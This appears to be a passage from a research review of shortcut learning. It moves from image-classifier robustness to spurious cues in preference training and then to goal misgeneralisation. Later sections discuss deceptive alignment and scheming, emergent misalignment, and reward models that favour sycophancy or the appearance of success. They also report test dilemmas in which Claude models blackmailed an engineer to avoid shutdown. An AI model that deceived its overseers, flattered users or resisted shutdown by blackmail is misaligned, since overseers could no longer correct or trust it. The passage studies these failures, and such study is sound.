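With equal tuning, JTT was no better than ERM on Waterbirds, and group DRO was slightly worse than discarding 95% of the images. Much of the improvement in the original papers may therefore come from comparison with a poorly tuned baseline. ERM's 85.5% also depends on group labels, because the researchers used them to choose its settings.

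JTT's score fell from 86.7% to 62.5% when Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy instead. It needed surprisingly few labels, scoring 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many. Idrissi and colleagues also found that JTT did poorly without group labels at any stage. Averaged over four datasets, it scored 54.4%, compared with 57.9% for ERM and 63.1% for simple reweighting by class.

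*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also uses group information to select the final model for every method it tests, including those designed to train without it. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) accordingly classifies both JTT and DFR as methods supervised by group labels in the validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a developer who has such labels should also train on them, as DFR does.

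### Choosing a balanced subset by memorisation

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, select a small part of the training data without group labels and then train an ordinary ERM network on it. Like JTT, their method relies on the network learning the shortcut first. They prove that in a very wide network this happens early in training if

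βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ,

where α is the majority's share of the data and βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. When α is 0.95, the shortcut has to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. When α is 0.6, it has to be more than five times as strong. The two-weight model of gradient descent gives the same condition if each feature's strength is the square of its size. Fazla and Hashemi leave strength undefined for real images, so a developer can't check the condition in advance.

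Their method uses an example's average loss during training as an easily computed measure of how much a network has to memorise it. With a single network, this score mostly reflects the background, and an ordinary gull over a forest looks difficult, so they train two networks. After each epoch, the first network's training puts more weight on the examples with the lowest loss, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. The second trains with the logarithm of the first network's predicted probabilities added to its output, so learning the shortcut again does little to reduce its loss. Each image then has one score for the difficulty of its background and another for the difficulty of the bird.

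A clustering algorithm uses the first network's losses to separate images where the shortcut fails from those where it works. The method first selects images where the shortcut fails. If these don't fill the subset, it uses the bird scores to select the rest from the other cluster. For small subsets it takes images at all levels of difficulty, and for larger ones it takes the easiest.

An ERM network trained on 10% of Waterbirds chosen in this way reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%. A class-balanced ERM network trained on all the data scored 81.2%, and one trained on a random 10% scored 62.2%. A random subset balanced using group labels did slightly better, at 92.7%. These results suggest that the method succeeds mainly by finding the minority images. The subset size also suits this dataset. Waterbirds has 240 minority images and 10% of it is about 480 images, so in a perfect selection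 the background would match the bird in half the images.

A dataset of coloured digits is a harder test because colour matches the label in 99.5% of the examples. A subset containing 10% of the data could therefore include at most 5% minority examples. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 56.6% with all the data to 83.4% with the subset, so choosing the examples evidently helped even when it could not balance the groups.

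### Several cues and missing labels

Each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups, so five cues and two labels give 64. The groups also shrink quickly. If Waterbirds had a second, independent cue that matched the label 95% of the time, both cues would be wrong in only about 12 of the 4,795 training images, and perhaps three of those would show waterbirds.

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on CelebA with 64 groups. They replaced the gender label with a related one, whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the exact labels and 37.8% for ERM. Group DRO can therefore still improve on ERM when the labels are imprecise, but this dataset has more than 160,000 training images and only one of the known cues was a problem.

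Methods that look for a network's mistakes don't need a list of cues, but they may not reveal what caused the mistakes. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that a subset with many errors does not show whether one cue is responsible, several are, or the images lack the evidence the task requires. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that group labels miss subtle cues, such as particular pixels. It instead looks for shortcuts in a trained network's internal features, then retrains the network so that relying on them increases the loss.

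Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared group DRO and DFR with three methods based on explanations of a network's decisions. They used little data, very strong correlations and a validation set as skewed as the training set, which left too few minority examples to choose settings reliably. They also tried to infer the group labels by clustering heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each decision, but this worked poorly when the features were complex or the minority was very small.

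The explanation-based methods generally did better. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images that break the correlation, was the most consistent of them. A comparison by another team would be useful, because Bender helped develop that method and the researchers applied group DRO only to networks that had already learned the shortcut.

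## Shortcuts learned from human preferences

Companies train language models partly on human judgements of quality. An annotator marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the training data record the choice but not the reason for it. If the better answers also tend to be longer, length predicts the label, much as a grassy background predicts the label "cow" in photographs, and a model can learn to favour long answers instead of good ones.

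### Training on pairs of answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

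Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The loss for the pair is −ln σ(m), where m is the better answer's score minus the worse answer's. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly. If the reward model overvalues length, the language model will learn to write longer answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss but no separate reward model. It calculates the score from the language model itself:

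r = β · ln [ p(answer) / p_ref(answer) ].

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer, p_ref is the probability assigned by a fixed copy of the model from before training, and β is a constant that controls how far the model moves from that copy. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the better answer 20 times as likely as before and the worse answer half as likely. The margin is 0.1 · (ln 20 − ln 0.5), or about 0.37, which corresponds to a 59% chance that an annotator prefers the better answer.

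### Length, flattery and the appearance of success

A careful answer often needs more words than a careless one, so length can predict which answer annotators prefer even if they don't care about length. Tidy formatting can predict their preferences in the same way. For an AI agent, a convincing report of success usually accompanies real success, because the easiest way to look successful is often to do the task. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds to these features the use of unnecessary jargon and vagueness, where an answer touches on many points without saying much about any of them.

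Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, can enter the data more directly, because annotators may prefer answers that agree with them and rate those answers higher. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* treats verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as examples of the same problem, since all three can predict human preferences without making an answer better.

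*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for length bias with maths questions, because a correct solution can be made longer and remain correct. Each question has an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a wordy correct one (477 words). An older reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa, gave the wordy answers higher scores. Some of the newest reward models penalise wordiness, which is also a bias and could lead a model to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

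Removing length bias can therefore harm the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two remedies, one that balances length in the training data and one that gives the reward model a separate output for length. Both weakened the link between length and reward. But they also lowered the model's overall agreement with annotators and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

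Scoring answers against a written checklist doesn't solve the problem either. In one such system, criteria that check whether something is present carried 90.2% of the total weight, and longer answers tended to satisfy more of them.

Other biases are harder to anticipate. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B and found six suspicious preferences, including ones for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists overconfidence, the order of the answers, extra blank space and invented supporting details among the known biases.

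### A linear model of preferences

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse how DPO learns such cues. They describe each answer by a list of features and assume that the model's score is a weighted sum of them. Core features, such as accuracy, determine an answer's true utility. Spurious features, such as length, do not. For one feature of each kind, the margin is

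m = β · (w_c · d_c + w_s · d_s),

where d_c and d_s are the differences between the better and worse answers, and w_c and w_s are the changes in the two weights since the start of training. With this margin, DPO is ordinary logistic regression on differences between answers.

Moya and colleagues also assume that training changes the weights only slightly, so that margins stay well below 1. This lets them replace σ(m) with ½ + m/4, which is accurate to within 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1. They can then solve for the weights that minimise the loss with unlimited data. If both features are scaled so that their average squared difference is 1, the weight on the spurious feature is

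w_s = (2/β) · (μ_s − ρ · μ_c) / (1 − ρ²).

Here μ_c and μ_s are the average differences between better and worse answers, and ρ is the correlation between the two features' differences.

Their theorem states that if μ_s or ρ is not zero, then w_s is "generically" not zero. More data from the same source would not change this, because the formula already assumes unlimited data. In a second theorem, they divide the error under new conditions into one part caused by the limited sample and another caused by relying on the spurious feature, and only the first shrinks as the dataset grows.

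### Where the spurious weight comes from

The word "generically" excludes cases where μ_s and ρ · μ_c are exactly equal. Moya and colleagues describe such cases as having measure zero, meaning that randomly chosen values would almost never produce one. But the two are equal in one very natural case, when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a small weight k on the core feature and ignore the spurious one. Then μ_c is k/2 and μ_s is ρ · k/2, so the two terms cancel and w_s is zero.

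This also holds without the small-margin approximation. If a logistic regression has access to the features that determine the labels, and the labels follow the logistic formula, then with unlimited data it recovers the true weights, including the zero weight on length. A correlation between length and quality is therefore not enough to produce a weight on length that persists as the data grows.

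The theorem is still correct, but something else has to produce the weight. In their experiments, it comes from several different sources.

| Experiment | Why the spurious features receive weight |
|---|---|
| Linear model with labels based on all features | The simulated annotators reward the spurious features |
| Linear reward model with five items | The spurious feature differs only when one core feature differs by the same amount, so the data can't separate them |
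| Neural network | The core features are noisy measures of quality, while one spurious feature is a precise one |
| Language model choosing hotels | A program sets the spurious features according to each hotel's utility |

The neural network experiment is probably the most relevant to real systems. A hidden number for quality determines the labels, and each of the ten core features equals this number plus noise of size 1.0. Averaging the core features reduces the noise to about 0.32, but the most precise spurious feature has noise of only 0.15, so even a perfect optimiser would use it.

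The linear formula shows how a model that measures quality imperfectly comes to put weight on length. Suppose the model's estimate of an answer's quality has a correlation of 0.9 with the true quality, length has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and the errors are independent. Annotators judge only by the true quality. The estimate then receives 67% of the weight that annotators give to quality, and length receives 32%. With a perfect estimate, these figures would be 100% and 0%. Language models can measure length much more easily than they can check a proof, so this effect seems likely to matter in practice.

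Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) write in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the paper, that the problem occurs even when the data contain no misspecified preferences. This is true when the model measures quality imperfectly, as in this example, but not when it has exact access to the core features, has the correct functional form and is trained to convergence.

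Stopping training early can also leave weight on spurious features. The first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to μ, so length gains weight whenever the better answers are longer on average. With perfect measurement and a correlation of 0.8 between length and quality, the linear equations predict that the weight on length will rise to about 34% of the core feature's final weight and then fall back towards zero. When Moya and colleagues simulated annotators who used only core features, the spurious weights rose and then drifted down, but they were still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps. Developers often train with DPO for a single pass through the data, as in the hotel experiment, so they may stop while such weights are still large.

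Another linear experiment by Moya and colleagues is harder to explain. They report that the labels depended only on the core features, yet accuracy stayed just below 50% when they reversed the spurious correlation, even with 50,000 pairs. They also limited the size of the weights, which can leave some weight on spurious features, but this alone should not reduce accuracy to chance.

### Training on ties

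Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, such as a short answer and a longer one with the same content. They label one answer in each pair as better at random and leave the loss function unchanged.

Let m be the score of the longer answer minus that of the shorter one. Since each label is equally likely, the average loss is

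L(m) = −½ · ln σ(m) − ½ · ln σ(−m),

and its slope is

dL/dm = ½ · [σ(m) − σ(−m)].

The slope of the loss has the same sign as the margin m, so the loss is lowest at m = 0. When m isn't zero, the two labels don't cancel, because the model's more confident mistakes have larger gradients. If the longer answer's score is 2 higher, a label in its favour raises the margin with a gradient of size 0.12, while a label against it lowers the margin with a gradient of size 0.88.

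In the linear model, the core features of the two answers are identical, so d_c is zero and the margin is β · w_s · d_s. This margin does not depend on w_c, so the gradient on w_c is zero. Training can reduce the loss only by moving w_s towards zero. Once w_s reaches zero, its gradient is also zero, so more ties do not make the model penalize long answers.

The core weights can still change indirectly, because the model has to fit the ordinary pairs while relying less on the spurious features. In an experiment with a linear model, the core weights moved about 80% of the way towards the values learned from data without spurious features.

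Moya and colleagues also derive how much the spurious weights shrink. If a share α of the pairs are ordinary, and the spurious features have variance λ in ordinary pairs and τ in ties, the weights fall to at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)τ)

of their original size. With a variance five times as large in the ties, making 10% of the pairs ties reduces the weights to at most 64%, and making 30% ties reduces them to at most 32%. The proof assumes that the ties do not indirectly strengthen the pull towards the spurious features, which can happen when several features are correlated.

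The gradient argument requires the core features to match, and equal quality doesn't guarantee that. A cheap hotel far from the centre and an expensive one nearby may be equally good, but their core features, price and distance, differ, so training on that pair can change the weights on both. If the model already balances price and distance correctly, their effects cancel and those weights stay the same.

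### Results for networks and language models

Moya and colleagues tested ties on a small neural network whose inputs mixed core and spurious features. With ordinary pairs only, its accuracy under reversed correlations was about 25%, half the accuracy of guessing, and it stayed there as they increased the data from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy reached about 70%, though the improvement became clear only with larger datasets. Thornley and colleagues report that accuracy reached that level at 32,000 pairs.

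The language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had to choose the better of two invented hotels. A hotel's utility depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, including the street number, the building's age and the size of the lobby, were almost perfectly correlated with utility in the training data. The model trained on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with ties added so that they made up 30% of the total.

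| Training data | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties that differ little in spurious features | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties that differ greatly in spurious features | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, but the second kind helped much more under the reversed correlation, so the improvement can't come just from having more examples. In a separate test, adding 10% ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 11.4 points, and adding 50% raised it from 64.1% to 86.4%.

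Without ties, the language model still chose the better hotel in 64% of the reversed pairs, so it relied on the spurious details less than the neural network did. A model that ignored them should score about the same on all three tests, but the best model did worse with no correlation than with a reversed one. Reliance on the spurious details doesn't explain that order, so the tests may also have differed in difficulty.

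Since the researchers knew which details were spurious, they could also have removed the correlation directly by assigning those details at random in the ordinary pairs, which is standard data augmentation. They leave comparisons with other remedies to future work.

A tie has little effect if the model already scores both answers equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore first train a model on ordinary pairs, then choose the ties whose two answers it scores most differently. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on a version of the hotel task with reversed correlations was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. They also added emojis to real answers from a safety dataset so that the safer answer usually had more. Choosing ties by score difference raised accuracy there from 59.3% to 68.4%. Both experiments used the same small language model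 and cues that the researchers had inserted, so they do not show whether ties reduce the length bias or flattery that models learn from natural data.

### Who decides that two answers are equal?

Thornley and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark two answers as equally good. They have the impression that some companies already do this but leave those pairs out of training. A language model could also rewrite an answer in many ways without changing its quality, and people or other models could check the result. If the equally good pairs vary widely, training on them can reduce the weight on spurious features that nobody has identified.

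The judge who identifies ties may be using the same shortcut as the model. If the judge misses an error in one answer and calls the pair a tie, random labels teach the model that the error doesn't matter. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a reader describes a case where the original labels come from quick judgements and ties can only be found with slower, more careful ones. A co-author agrees that ties could then reduce the model's reliance on what looks good at a glance, but could not correct the careful judge's mistakes.

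Developers could instead collect pairs in which the better answer has less of the spurious feature, such as a short correct answer paired with a long wrong one. Thornley and colleagues expect each such pair to reduce the reward model's weight on that feature more than a tie does, especially when that weight is small. But the developer has to know the feature in advance, and too many of these pairs could make the weight negative. The reward model would then penalise long answers, as some of the newest reward models do.

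### Remedies for reward models

RRM, a 2025 method for training reward models, also uses neutral pairs. It gives each pair a label of one half instead of randomly choosing a winner. For any one pair, the average loss is the same as in tie training with balanced labels, so both methods push the margin towards zero. They differ mainly in how they construct the pairs and which model they train.

*RewardExplainer* also used the suspicious preferences it found to create extra training data, and fine-tuned three reward models on it. All three improved on two tests of bias and largely kept their performance on a general test. Unlike training on varied ties, this remedy targets only preferences the method has already found.

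*BiasReducer* (2026), another method for reducing bias in reward models, covers attributes such as length, formatting and sycophancy. One of its three tests uses real human preferences between pairs of answers. In each pair, people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

Such pairs test natural biases more directly than invented hotels do. But people preferred the shorter answer in every pair, so a reward model that had learned to penalise length would score well. A developer would also need to check pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

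Correcting one bias can also strengthen another, as with deleted packet fields and watermarks on photographs. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to change when developers correct for length. A shorter answer can still flatter the user or sound more certain than it should, and a test that measures only length would miss both.

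## When the shortcut is a goal

An agent, a system that takes a series of actions, can learn to pursue the wrong goal much as a classifier can learn to rely on the wrong feature. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something that merely correlated with the intended goal during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the first experimental examples in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings gets stuck or acts at random. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

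### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

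Such an agent will often hit the coin by accident, so its score means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right past it, so the difference may be due to its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

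Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply running right by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times that it got there. The critic is a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin's visibility made no discernible difference to them. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

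When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much less likely to run past it in the tests, and more randomisation helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. Both changes weaken the correlation between running to the end and earning the reward, much as tie training does for length in human preferences.

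A little variation in the goal's location isn't always enough to prevent the shortcut. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

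### Several goals that earn the same reward

On the original CoinRun levels, running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward. The training data does not distinguish between the two goals, so the outcome depends on which one the learning process favours, as with a classifier that could use either shape or position. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape like the image networks that Scimeca and colleagues tested.

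Agents may also learn a substitute goal because it comes up more often than the real one. In a game called Keys and Chests, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

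The new problem here is that the agent uses its skills to pursue the wrong goal. A classifier that relies on grass gives a wrong label, and the error has no further effect unless somebody acts on it. An agent takes many steps, and the better it is at getting past obstacles, the further it can get toward the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues worry that a very capable system with the wrong goal might deceive its operators or stop them from switching it off. The CoinRun failure was not reward hacking, because the reward was correct and the agent scored badly on it.

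The word "goal" describes behaviour here and doesn't imply that the agent has a wish for anything. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of a path τ that the agent takes in the test environment. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as a device with fixed reactions to what is in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and

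p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ),

on average over such paths. They simulated the comparison on a small grid. For paths that led reliably to the goal's old position, the probability of the first explanation was above 99.9%. For paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start, it was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers have to judge from experiments like the one with the permeable wall.

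### Could a preference for simplicity favour deception?

Moving the coin exposes an agent that has only learned to run to the right. In a talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considered a case that tests of behaviour in training would not expose. He assumes that developers will eventually train on situations so varied that a model has to understand exactly what they want to do well. Both a model with the intended goal and a deceptively aligned model will then behave well in training. The deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and behaves well only so that it can pursue that goal later.

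Hubinger's simplicity argument divides a model's description into three parts:

total length = world model + planning procedure + goal.

He thinks the first two are about the same for every model that does well. The intended goal may need a long description if the developers' wishes are complicated. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins forever, so the description of its goal can be very short. If training favours short descriptions, it should favour the deceptive model.

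More data usually helps against a simple but wrong solution because the solution's errors add up, as in the compression account of simplicity bias. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to reach a similar conclusion about misaligned solutions. But Hubinger's deceptive model makes no extra errors in training, so more data of the same kind would never favour the aligned solution.

Hubinger does see one disadvantage for deception, which is that a deceptive model needs extra computation to work out from its own goal that it should behave well for now. Training that favoured fast solutions would therefore make deception less likely, but he thinks it would also make models generalise badly. He acknowledges that researchers have a poor understanding of which solutions neural network training favours. In a comment, he still put the chance of eventually getting deceptive alignment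 at about 90% if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, though he asked readers not to take the figure too seriously.

One reply is that simplicity may be neutral or even helpful. In another comment on the talk, Robert Kirk points out that a deceptive model also has to represent what the developers want in order to imitate it. An aligned model needs only a pointer to the same representation to use it as its goal. The aligned model may even be simpler overall, since it doesn't have to plan as far ahead.

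In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model could save by having a deceptive goal. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could each become its goal, 50 bits are enough to identify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a deceptive goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

The reason Carlsmith finds most compelling for simplicity to matter is that it frees parameters for other uses. If that is why it matters, the fifty-bit saving is negligible. Under a strict simplicity prior, however, every extra bit halves a solution's probability, so the saving would make the deceptive goal about 10¹⁵ times as probable. The argument therefore depends heavily on how closely network training follows such a prior.

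Training clearly doesn't always favour the simplest rule, since the steepest path to a low loss can end at a rule that is far from the simplest. Carlsmith also notes an implausible consequence of a strict preference for simplicity. A model trained only to collect gold coins would end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen played no part in its training.

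Hubinger's second version of the argument relies on the path of training instead. He argues that once a model understands how it is being trained, turning an imperfect goal into a long-term one is a small change that immediately makes the model act as if it had the intended goal. Kirk doubts that the change is small, because the model first needs to be able to plan over long periods. Neither has an experiment to settle this.

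Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute the related claim that deception is likely because so many goals could motivate it. The same reasoning would imply that networks never generalise. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers are wrong on almost all the others, yet the network generalised to new problems. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually, whereas a deceptive model must change its behaviour abruptly when an opportunity arises. They put the probability that such scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

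Their parody is a good objection to counting every function equally, but Hubinger weights solutions by simplicity, and a simplicity prior also predicts that networks will learn addition. In the comments on their essay, one reader offers CoinRun as further evidence against counting, because the agent learned to seek the coin even though an astronomical number of strange goals would also have fitted the training levels, a few of which had randomly placed coins. Another reader replies that a CoinRun agent is far too limited to scheme, so the strange goals would have earned it less reward in training. That seems right, so CoinRun can show how simple agents learn one goal rather than another, but not whether a much more capable agent would deceive its developers.

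### Narrow lessons with broad effects

A language model fine-tuned only on examples of one kind of bad behaviour could learn to behave badly just in that area or in general. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when users asked about other subjects. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

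A language model has already learned to imitate many kinds of people, so a general shift towards a malicious character may be easier to learn than a new rule that applies only to code, even though the narrow rule would change less of the model's behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) explains the effect this way.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a character in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in its internal activity lay along similar directions across four unrelated subject areas. Removing these directions from the activity throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while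 removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that the model used an existing structure. It is weaker evidence about why the model learned the broad lesson instead of the narrow one, because removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour. In Nadaf's runs, training on the security-course version of the code also produced at least as many misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) as training on the plain version (1.8–5.2%), so the contrast Betley and colleagues found did not appear in this model.

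In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did. The form of the examples evidently matters as well as their subject.

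In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could find a narrower solution. In most cases, the better a model fitted its narrow training data, the more harmful its answers to unrelated questions became. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which change the size of the training steps over time. No schedule produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. A narrower solution may still exist, since this test varied only the schedule and used one model and one dataset.

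The effect may also be less stable than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but much of this apparent cure came from a difference in answer length. With the lengths equalised, models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. The length difference had misled the researchers about what their models had learned, just as length can distort a reward model's scores for quality.

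### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

Inoculation prompting tries to keep a model from learning a bad trait in general by asking for that trait during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples of insecure code. The trained model rarely showed broad misalignment when tested without the instruction.

Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) suggests that training pushes a trait towards the level that the examples reward. If the instruction already produces that level, the model has little left to learn, and its default behaviour changes less. This resembles gradient starvation, except that an instruction takes the place of the shortcut. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, the model does not learn to give them when the instruction is absent.

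If the explanation is right, instructions that bring out the trait more strongly before training should protect better, and Wichers and colleagues found that they do. Developers can therefore compare many instructions with little compute before training. But a safe model may refuse to follow such instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts for emergent misalignment often failed to produce the bad behaviour. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

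Inoculation also leaves the trait in the model. The inoculated models became misaligned again when researchers told them "You are evil". Even the instruction "You write secure code" brought out some of the behaviour, perhaps because any mention of writing code resembled the training examples. The method makes the bad behaviour depend on a cue, and developers can't be sure which other prompts will trigger it.

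### Training on cases that resemble the test

Developers can also train a model directly on examples of good behaviour, but the examples may again fit both a narrow lesson and a broad one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests. The tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

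| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas of the same kind, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of good actions had surprisingly little effect, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding reasons helped much more. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits that covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. A low score after this training is like high accuracy on a random test split, since the test cases share too much with the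 training cases.

The advice data looked quite different from the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. The model trained on this data did best overall on an older version of the audit. Claude had also rewritten the answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of the tests, so the difference in subject can't be the only reason it did well.

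The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar gap. It almost never resorted to blackmail in tests that resembled the dilemmas Anthropic had trained it on, but in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because nearly all of the earlier safety training used ordinary chats without tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including stories about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, so some of its good behaviour apparently depended on the name. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to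 19%.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. They trained two models, each on documents describing different values, and then fine-tuned both on the same examples of good behaviour. After this fine-tuning, the models generalised to different values.
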